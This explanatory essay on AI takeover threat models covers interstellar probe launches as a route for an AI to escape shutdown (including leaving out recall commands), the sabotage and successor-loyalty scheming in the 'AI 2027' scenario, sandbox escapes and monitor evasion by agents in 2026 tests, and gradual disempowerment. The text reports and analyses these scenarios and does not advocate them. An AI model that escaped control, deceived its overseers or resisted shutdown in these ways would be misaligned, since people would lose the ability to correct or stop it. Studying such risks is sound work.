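| None | 1 kg | 99% | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ J | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes |

The six hours in the paper's title, *Eternity in six hours*, are therefore the slowest case. The times assume that the swarm turns a third of the Sun's output into usable power and that the launcher wastes half of that power. They also assume that two probes are sent to each galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest, to allow for collisions with dust. The last row is optimistic because a probe without a rocket relies on the expansion of the universe to slow it down, which works only for very distant galaxies.

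The result depends heavily on the assumed replicator mass of 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg take 500 tons as an upper limit, based on a probe that Freitas designed in 1980. With replicators that heavy, the launch would use the swarm's entire output for between 750 and 11,400 years. They call even this insignificant on a cosmic scale, but it would give opponents centuries rather than hours to interrupt the launch. Nobody has come close to a 30-gram replicator, and Borgue and Hein's 70-kilogram probe could make only two thirds of itself.

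Dust is another weak point, as Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge. If intergalactic space held ten times as many dangerous particles as they assume, each of the most distant galaxies would require about 700 trillion probes by their formula, instead of 40.

A single launch to a nearby star needs much less energy. Accelerating one of the 15-tonne fusion probes would take about as much as the whole world now uses in three years, and an industry running on 10,000 terawatts could launch one every two days. The launcher would be harder to build. An electromagnetic gun would need a barrel six million kilometres long, about 16 times the distance to the Moon, even if it accelerated the probe at a million times Earth's gravity. A laser or particle beam could push the probe without a barrel, but the machine would still be huge, and people could see and attack it before it was ready.

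### Whether anyone could catch a probe

Suppose a probe travels at speed v₁, and a pursuer leaves T years later at a higher speed v₂, with both speeds given as fractions of the speed of light. The pursuer catches the probe after

t = v₁T/(v₂ − v₁)

years of flight. The table shows the result when the probe has a ten-year lead.

| Speed of the probe | Speed of the pursuer | Years until the pursuer catches up |
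|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 99% | 10 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 1,100 |
| 99% | 100% (a radio message) | 990 |
| 99.9% | 100% (a radio message) | 9,990 |

A probe may reach its destination before a pursuer can catch it, even if the chase would take only ten years. The nearest star beyond the Sun is 4.2 light-years away, so a probe travelling at half the speed of light would arrive after eight and a half years. If it had a ten-year lead, it would arrive before the pursuer left. With that lead over a pursuer at 99% of light speed, any probe faster than about 30% of light speed would reach the star first. With a one-year lead, the probe would have to travel faster than 80% of light speed.

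The faster the probe reproduces, the more it could do before the pursuer arrived. The half-light-speed probe would have almost six years. Freitas's 1980 design needed 500 years to make one copy, so it would barely have started its first, but an industry that doubled every month would have had time for about 70 doublings.

Over longer distances, speed matters more than a head start. Olson's *Capturing the cosmos* compares a probe at 50% of light speed with a rival at 51%. The rival reaches the nearest large galaxy 100,000 years sooner, so it would arrive first even if it left a millennium later. By the same arithmetic, a probe at 99.9% could leave about 23,000 years after one at 99% and still get there first. The first launch may therefore settle who gets the nearby stars, but the contest for other galaxies stays open as long as somebody can still launch faster probes.

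A pursuer also has to find its target. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine a coasting probe with a cross-section of one square centimetre. At 99% of light speed, a grain of about a billionth of a gram would hit it with the energy of a grenade, so a pursuer could easily destroy it if it could aim well enough. An agent that expected pursuit could send thousands of probes in different directions, and the pursuer would have to catch all of them.

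A radio message travels faster than any probe, but it can stop a probe only if the probe is designed to receive the message and carry it out. People could build a recall command into their own probes. An agent that wanted to protect its goal would leave one out because a rival might use it, so recall is least likely to work on the probes that people would most want to stop.

Rival probes could guard distant galaxies if they arrived first. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a civilisation might send "police probes" everywhere to prevent anyone from escaping its control. Removing probes that have already multiplied would be harder. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019) models probes that evolve to prey on others. It and *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) both conclude that such predators would not reduce the number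 of probes enough to explain why nobody has seen one. Purpose-built hunters might do better, since they could keep searching after their prey became scarce, but they would have to find every survivor that could still reproduce.

### Galaxies that move out of reach

The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so light that leaves Earth today will never reach the most distant galaxies. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calls the region that this light can reach the affectable universe. Its radius is about 16.5 billion light-years, and it contains less than 5% of the galaxies astronomers can observe. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already outside it. These limits assume that the expansion keeps accelerating, which Ord describes as the leading view but not settled science.

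Slower probes can reach fewer stars. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimates that probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach about 6 × 10¹⁸ stars, and probes at 99% of the speed of light about 2 × 10²⁰, more than 30 times as many.

The same expansion limits how far anybody could supervise what the probes did. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates what share of the volume settled by an expanding civilisation could exchange a given number of signals with home. If the civilisation expands at a fraction v of light speed, the share that can exchange n signals, starting with one from the colony, is

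1/(1 + vn)³.

If the probes travelled at half the speed of light, those in 30% of the volume they settled could send a report home, but only those in 12.5% could also receive a reply. Close to light speed, the shares fall to 12.5% and less than 4%. The agent could therefore correct its probes' mistakes in only a small part of the region they settled, and would have to put everything that mattered into their original instructions.

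If a probe kept up 99% of light speed relative to the galaxies it passed, a message could leave as much as 170 million years later and still catch it, despite the expansion of the universe. For people trying to stop the probe within a human lifetime of its launch, the main difficulty would be getting it to obey, or destroying it before it reproduced.

### Whether an agent should hurry

Ord estimates that about three galaxies a year pass permanently out of reach, out of the billions in the affectable universe. The radius of this region is about 16.5 billion light-years and shrinks by about one light-year a year, so the region loses about 3/16.5 billion of its volume annually. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, puts the loss at roughly one part in five billion a year and concludes that humanity has no need to rush.

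The same calculation applies to an agent that values every galaxy equally. Waiting a year would be worthwhile if it raised the expected return by more than one part in five billion. A century of research would reduce the return by one part in 50 million, but if it raised the probes' speed from 50% to 80% of light speed, they could reach more than six times as many galaxies. An agent with no rivals should therefore spend a long time improving its probes.

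An agent that people might shut down next year, by contrast, could lose everything by waiting. That risk, rather than cosmology, gives it reason to launch the best probe it has and improve the design later if it survives.

Once an agent has secured its resources, it may also have a reason to wait before using them, because computation can take less energy in a colder universe. Under a law of physics called Landauer's limit, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant (unrelated to the k used for reproduction). Space is now at about 3 kelvin, but in 1.4 trillion years it will have cooled to about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, conclude that the same energy could then power about 10³⁰ times as much computation. They suggest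 that old civilisations may have gathered material early and are now waiting for the universe to cool, which they call the aestivation hypothesis, after animals that sleep through the hot season.

On these figures, Earth's mass alone could eventually power more computation than burning the whole observable universe would today. An agent with a modest goal might therefore have no need to expand. Sandberg and colleagues point out that staying put would be risky if others were expanding.

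Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the argument for waiting until the universe is colder. Sandberg and colleagues assume that a computer must get rid of its disorder by heating the background radiation. Bennett and colleagues answer that it could instead transfer the disorder to any matter that has not yet reached equilibrium, which works just as well at today's temperatures. An agent would gain by waiting only after it had taken control of all accessible matter and brought it to equilibrium. The objection seems right, because the universe is still full of hot stars and cold gas.

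For anyone in an agent's path, the dispute matters less than it seems, because even an agent that planned to wait would secure material early. Bennett and colleagues find that the cooling of the universe gives such an agent an additional reason to control as much as possible. Planning to wait would not slow its probes either, since instructions to save resources for later weigh almost nothing.

A goal limited to one place might not keep an agent at home either. Olson quotes Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence concerned only with its home planet could still use distant resources to compute better plans and build stronger defences. Olson replies that such an agent would gain nothing from colonies too far to signal home, which could fill up to seven eighths of the volume it could settle. The remaining eighth would still contain an enormous number of galaxies.

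In *Capturing the cosmos*, Olson also doubts that an AI would launch probes simply because its makers forgot to limit it. He thinks an instruction to stay within a small region should be much easier to write than one to make everyone happy. This is plausible because a boundary in space is easy to define. But developers would have to make sure the system followed the instruction even when crossing the boundary would help it.

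### Why no probes have arrived here

If self-replicating probes are possible, another civilisation might have launched them long ago. As *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) recounts, Michael Hart argued that the absence of extraterrestrials on Earth is evidence that there are not many civilisations able to expand. Frank Tipler extended the argument to machines in 1980. A single such probe and its descendants could explore every star in the Milky Way, perhaps in as little as ten million years, about a thousandth of the galaxy's age. Tipler concluded that no other intelligent beings exist.

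Armstrong and Sandberg make the puzzle harder by including other galaxies. Probes that left two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from any of about 2.6 million galaxies. If they left five billion years ago at 99% of the speed of light, the number rises to 388 million.

One possible answer is that probes cannot keep reproducing. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that copying errors would accumulate until the probes broke down, leaving each civilisation with a small sphere of probes around it. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues instead that probes could preserve their instructions accurately and would continue to spread as long as they reproduced faster than they failed, meaning that k exceeded 1. The number of generations also matters. If 99% of copies were sound in each generation,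 22% of lineages would remain sound after 150 generations, compared with 98% after two. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes need only two or three generations to reach nearly every star, because each one launches many others directly at distant targets.

Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that advanced civilisations would avoid building probes that might overrun the galaxy. A later review, Wiley's *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011), found little merit in some of the criticisms of the probe argument, according to Barlow's *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes* (2012). Restraint can explain the absence of visible probes only if every group able to launch one, in every civilisation, exercises it. It also would not protect against an AI system that did not share its makers' caution.

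Other explanations are fully compatible with the threshold. Intelligent life may be so rare that nobody within range has developed the necessary technology. Probes may also be on their way, or already here but hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* proposes that few civilisations survive long enough to build an autonomous industry in space, and that those that do may expand inconspicuously.

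AI takeovers would not by themselves explain why we see no sign of other civilisations, since an AI that destroyed its makers and then expanded should have arrived here too. The absence of probes is some evidence that reproduction between stars is harder than Armstrong and Sandberg suppose. But it could equally mean that intelligent life is rare, so it gives little reassurance about what an AI system from Earth could do.

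### What a launch adds to the loss of control

If an AI system already runs an industry that people cannot stop, launching probes barely reduces human control any further. The launch would matter later if people or a friendlier AI defeated the system at home, because they could then recover the solar system but perhaps not the nearby stars.

The launch would matter more if it came before the other losses, for example if a system sent out a small probe and people then shut down the system on Earth. People would still control Earth, and even a probe travelling close to light speed would need at least about eight and a half years to reach the nearest star and send anything back. But they could no longer be certain that the system was gone, so leaving space undefended would no longer be an option.

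A launch could also make the agent more dangerous to the people it left behind. Olson warns that whoever launches first has an incentive to prevent every later launch, because a faster probe can overtake a slower one. An AI system that cared about distant galaxies would therefore have a reason to keep people from building launchers, even if it no longer needed anything from Earth.

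## Losing the ability to change course before any takeover

Launching a probe is the last physical event among the proposed points of no return. Some writers think that the decisive moment comes before any of these events, while people still run every government and own every data centre, and that it may pass unnoticed.

### The day it becomes too late to reduce the risk

Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover* defines the point of no return as the day "we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". That day could come years before an AI system controls armies or governments. Kokotajlo wrote the essay partly with careers in mind, because a plan that takes ten years to produce results is useless if the outcome is settled in five.

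- A superhuman agent exists but nobody has released it. Nobody knows how to align it, which means making its goals match what people want, and rivals will soon build and release their own. There is too little time to persuade them to stop, and the only defence against their agents is another unaligned agent.
- Weaker AI systems spread through the economy. Their abilities improve much faster than the methods for keeping them safe, and they earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown.
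- AI persuasion tools make public debate so partisan that no government or AI company will take warnings seriously. AI is not yet very capable at anything except persuasion.

Only the first example requires a superhuman system, and the third doesn't require an agent with its own goals. The off switches could still work in all three, but people lack the time or the will to use them. Kokotajlo adds that influence might gradually disappear over several years, and that this may already have begun.

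His definition concerns people who are trying to reduce AI risk. But a government worried only about jobs might still slow AI down after safety researchers had lost all their influence, so it matters more whether anyone can still change the outcome.

### Whether economic growth would give a warning

AI might speed up the economy before it threatens anyone's control. Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now, so people would almost certainly notice.

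In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that the point of no return could easily come before growth visibly accelerates. Advances in AI would cause both, but perhaps through different abilities and after different delays. Suppose AI that can transform the economy arrives in year 0, and companies need five years to build the products and factories that use it. AI that can gain political control arrives in year 2 and needs one year to do so. The point of no return then comes in year 3, two years before growth accelerates, even though the economically useful AI came first.

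Kokotajlo gives several reasons why political power might come sooner. An AI system that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but a political faction might pay that much for a brilliant strategist. An unaligned system could win without conquering anything at first, by neutralising its opponents, whom he described in 2020 as a tiny group of researchers and "weirdos" who write blog posts. If its safety training had failed, it would only have to persuade powerful people that the training had worked, and many respected experts would probably be telling them so already. Rival governments might also keep their best AI to themselves, so that it did little for the wider economy.

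Kokotajlo uses European colonialism as a historical example, though he warns against relying heavily on the analogy. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output did not pick up much until around 1850. In a comment on the essay, Matthew Barnett adds that technologies such as the steam engine and the computer required costly reorganisation, which can reduce growth at first.

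According to Kokotajlo's later account of their conversation, Christiano was not convinced and still expected growth to accelerate first. He thought companies would develop AI products much faster than they had developed earlier technologies, and could deploy each generation widely in the months or years before a substantially better one arrived.

Kokotajlo makes a better case that the two events are separate than that they will come in a particular order. He concedes that his arguments are not conclusive. A long list of ways to lose control early doesn't show how likely any of them is, and delays could also produce the opposite order. Companies can send new software to millions of customers in a day, while armies and ministries often take years to adopt anything. Even so, normal growth figures are poor evidence that plenty of time remains.

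### A worked timeline from *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and several colleagues later wrote AI 2027, a fictional scenario with two endings. In both, a company called OpenBrain builds and runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, an AI system better at AI research than any person. Researchers then find that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some safety tasks, which suggests the system has been sabotaging them. Other tests suggest it often thinks about deception and takeover. The evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

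In the "race" ending, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of the company. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to the American government. Agent-5 later merges its aims with those of a Chinese system, and their joint successor kills nearly everyone.

| Date in the scenario | Event | Time since the vote |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | – |
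| December 2027 | Probably the last month in which people could plausibly keep control | 2 months |
| End of 2028 | Factories make a million new robots a month | 14 months |
| Mid-2030 | Biological weapons kill most people, and drones kill the survivors | about 2 years 8 months |
| After mid-2030 | Robots spread through the solar system | over 2 years 8 months |
| By 2035 | Trillions of tons of material orbit the Sun as satellites | about 7 years |

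The committee's vote settles which ending follows, though one member voting differently would have produced a tie. The outcome doesn't become irreversible right away. In December Agent-5 still avoids an open coup because people could probably shut it down. They have the means to stop it for at least two months after the vote, but nothing happens that makes them want to.

In this story, humans lose control of the AI systems about a year before robot production reaches a million a month, and two and a half years before the killing. The industrial explosion, with a doubling time of about a year, therefore begins too late to serve as a warning. The absence of trouble is not a sign of safety either. By 2029 everybody understands that the AI systems could overpower them, and people trust the systems more with each week that passes without treachery.

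Economic growth does give some warning in Kokotajlo's scenario, which describes output as "ballooning" by the end of 2027, when people still have a last chance to change course. In this respect, the scenario is closer to Christiano's view than to Kokotajlo's own 2020 argument.

*AI 2027* helps work out what would have to happen and in what order, but it provides no evidence that these events will happen. It compares guessing the strategy of a system more capable than people to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The race ending also requires several separate failures. Agent-4 must have dangerous goals, its monitors must fail to produce decisive evidence, and officials must keep trusting its successor. A different result at any of these steps could have changed the ending.

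### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might lose control without the hostile AI or the vote in the race ending, as AI systems that nobody regards as rebellious take over more and more of society's work.

They argue that institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but also because institutions have needed people to do the work, pay taxes, fight wars and create culture. If AI systems can do these things more cheaply, institutions have less reason to look after people. Suppose a government raises 80% of its revenue by taxing wages. If a tenth of workers went on strike, it would lose 8% of its revenue for as long as the strike lasted. If AI-run companies later paid most of the tax and wages supplied only 10% of revenue, the same strike would cost the government 1%.

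When people lose influence in one area, they can lose it in others too. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying, which can lead to laws that favour more automation. AI-written news and entertainment can then make the change seem natural. Each decision to hand work to an AI system may be sensible for whoever makes it. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be a permanent loss of human influence, and they don't identify a single moment when this would happen.

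Some people might hand over authority to AI deliberately. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) cites an Axios report that some Anthropic employees had come to believe humanity would safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, disputed the reporting and rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI.

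One reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people don't need to work to have influence. Pensioners and shareholders live on what they own, and people could own the companies that AI runs. This works as long as ownership is widely spread and governments protect it, but a government that no longer depended on its citizens would have less reason to protect it. Another reply is that AI systems that really did what their users wanted could warn people that they were losing influence and help them organise. That would solve the problem of ignorance, but a company that understands exactly where automation is leading may still automate to avoid being undercut by its rivals.

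A slow process also leaves time for elections and new laws. Losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state can reinforce each other, but the total would stay limited if each loss caused, on average, a smaller one, as in a chain reaction with k below 1. Nobody has measured whether this feedback is strong enough to sustain itself.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt and obvious, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In an accumulative one, smaller harms from AI, including manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption, weaken society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived. This differs from gradual disempowerment, which could leave a rich and stable civilisation in which people no longer matter.

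A simple model shows how harms could accumulate for years before a society collapses. Suppose a society suffers five units of damage a year and repairs 10% of the outstanding damage. The damage levels off at 50 units, because repairs then match new harm. If the repair rate falls to 8% a year, the damage climbs towards 62.5 units. If the society collapses at 60 units, that happens about 20 years after the repair rate falls. People could prevent the collapse until then by repairing more or causing less harm. The point of no return comes when they lose the ability to do either, perhaps long before the collapse.

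One objection is that societies usually repair themselves, often faster after a frightening crisis. Also, several serious harms amount to an existential catastrophe only if the damage is permanent. Kasirzadeh's distinction between sudden and accumulating risks is still valuable, because a government that prepares only for a sudden takeover could overlook the accumulating kind.

### Whether the 2026 pauses held

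In 2026, AI companies tested whether they could still slow down. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused one stage of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run of that kind remained on hold while smaller ones continued. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company said it had "incurred great cost" in adding safeguards.

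OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after one of them used a configuration error to reach the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI set AI agents to attack its own defences. The agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then fixed the flaws they had used.

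OpenAI alone decided when to end the September pause, and outsiders could not confirm that the security work was complete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected the safeguards on its production systems, but neither group had verified the fixes.

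Anthropic's delay is longer and doesn't follow an incident. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risks of AI depend on the choices of developers and governments. He announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller research projects continue and that Anthropic will extend the delay if its security is not good enough by January. As of early December, it is too soon to know whether Anthropic will extend it.

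The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either the original date or the new one. Its author believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had already mentioned it in its October stock market prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The prospectus also warned investors that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors. But Anthropic kept releasing new products on schedule, including two models on 9 November. The delay therefore shows that Anthropic can postpone a future model, but it is little evidence of whether the company would give up current sales.

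Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. If a company trained such a model every four months, 14 days would be about 11% of the cycle, and 60 to 90 days would be half to three quarters of it. The slowdown would be smaller than these shares, because researchers could keep using the previous model.

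### Resistance to slowing down

These pauses lasted days or weeks, and people disagree about how much time safety research needs. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo directs, thinks many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he calls for companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international deal. Amodei thinks pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

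ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives some reason to doubt that the United States would lose its lead by slowing down. It estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies released models later, Chinese companies would have less to copy. Limits on computing power would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it. This weakens the argument that won the vote in *AI 2027*, though a lead of several months could not provide the many years that Lifland thinks are necessary.

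American politicians have disagreed over whether to regulate AI. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* reports that President Donald Trump dismissed the companies' calls for regulation in September. The speaker of the House of Representatives promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). In Utah, a Republican bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The White House called it "unfixable", and it died in the state senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) adds that the bill's author then unseated a state senator with 69.5% of the vote.

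The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But the new Congress's plans are unclear, and some incoming committee leaders, wanting to protect their own authority, have lobbied against a special panel on AI. The Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, short of the two thirds needed to override a presidential veto without Republican votes.

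A law that Trump signed in December also supports faster growth by speeding up permits for energy projects, which the White House says will allow more data centres. The law limits who can sue to stop a project, according to Associated Press' *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*, so local opponents may find it harder to block construction. In the same month, companies that had signed a White House accord on AI agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Nobody outside the companies can check a pause, but auditors could help with this if they have enough access and publish what they find.

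Kokotajlo's second example therefore only partly fits 2026. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow down to let risk prevention keep up, which suggests that capabilities were outrunning safety. But in the example, political opposition has made a slowdown impossible, whereas in 2026 the heads of two leading companies were asking for limits and many voters cared about the issue.

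### What would count as evidence

People can't directly observe how close they are to Kokotajlo's point of no return, because it depends on what they could still achieve if they tried. The definition also needs a number for how large a reduction in risk counts as "significantly" reducing it. If the best available policy could cut the risk from 30% to 15% this year, but only to 20% next year and 25% the year after, the ability to reduce it is shrinking. Without a threshold, though, no particular day is the last on which people could reduce the risk significantly.

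A pause is evidence that the point of no return has not passed, though a short one is weak evidence. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 20% chance that it has passed. They put the probability of seeing short voluntary pauses at 80% if people can still change course and 50% if they can't, since a brief pause requires little sacrifice either way. Seeing one should lower their estimate from 20% to about 14%. A year-long international halt with inspections would be much stronger evidence. If its probability were 20% when people could still change course and 1% when they couldn't, seeing it would lower the same initial estimate to about 1%.

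If no such halt occurred, the estimate would rise only to about 24%, because governments that could stop AI development may not want to. These probabilities are invented to illustrate why inaction is weak evidence that the point of no return has passed. The evidence would be stronger if governments tried hard to stop AI development and failed, for example because they couldn't find the data centres or couldn't run essential services without the AI systems.

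Even in hindsight, it may be unclear whether a point of no return was passed. Kokotajlo thinks that by 1700 non-Western peoples could do little to prevent European domination, yet most colonies became independent in the twentieth century. Independence did not bring back the dead or the lost cultures, so whether colonialism had a point of no return depends on which loss one means.

It would be more practical to compare the time a response needs with the time available. If aligning a superintelligence takes five more years and the leading country can slow down by only seven months on its own, it needs an agreement that provides at least another four years and five months. If negotiating that agreement takes two years and a rival could build a superintelligence in 18 months, the response would come six months too late. All these numbers are uncertain, but researchers can revise them as evidence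 arrives, and governments can gain time by preparing inspections and shutdown procedures early.

Governments could also rehearse switching off their AI systems. A ministry that did this for a day would learn which services stopped and how long staff took to restore them. A failed drill would reveal a growing dependence while people could still do something about it, although a successful one would not prove that they could stop an AI system that resisted.
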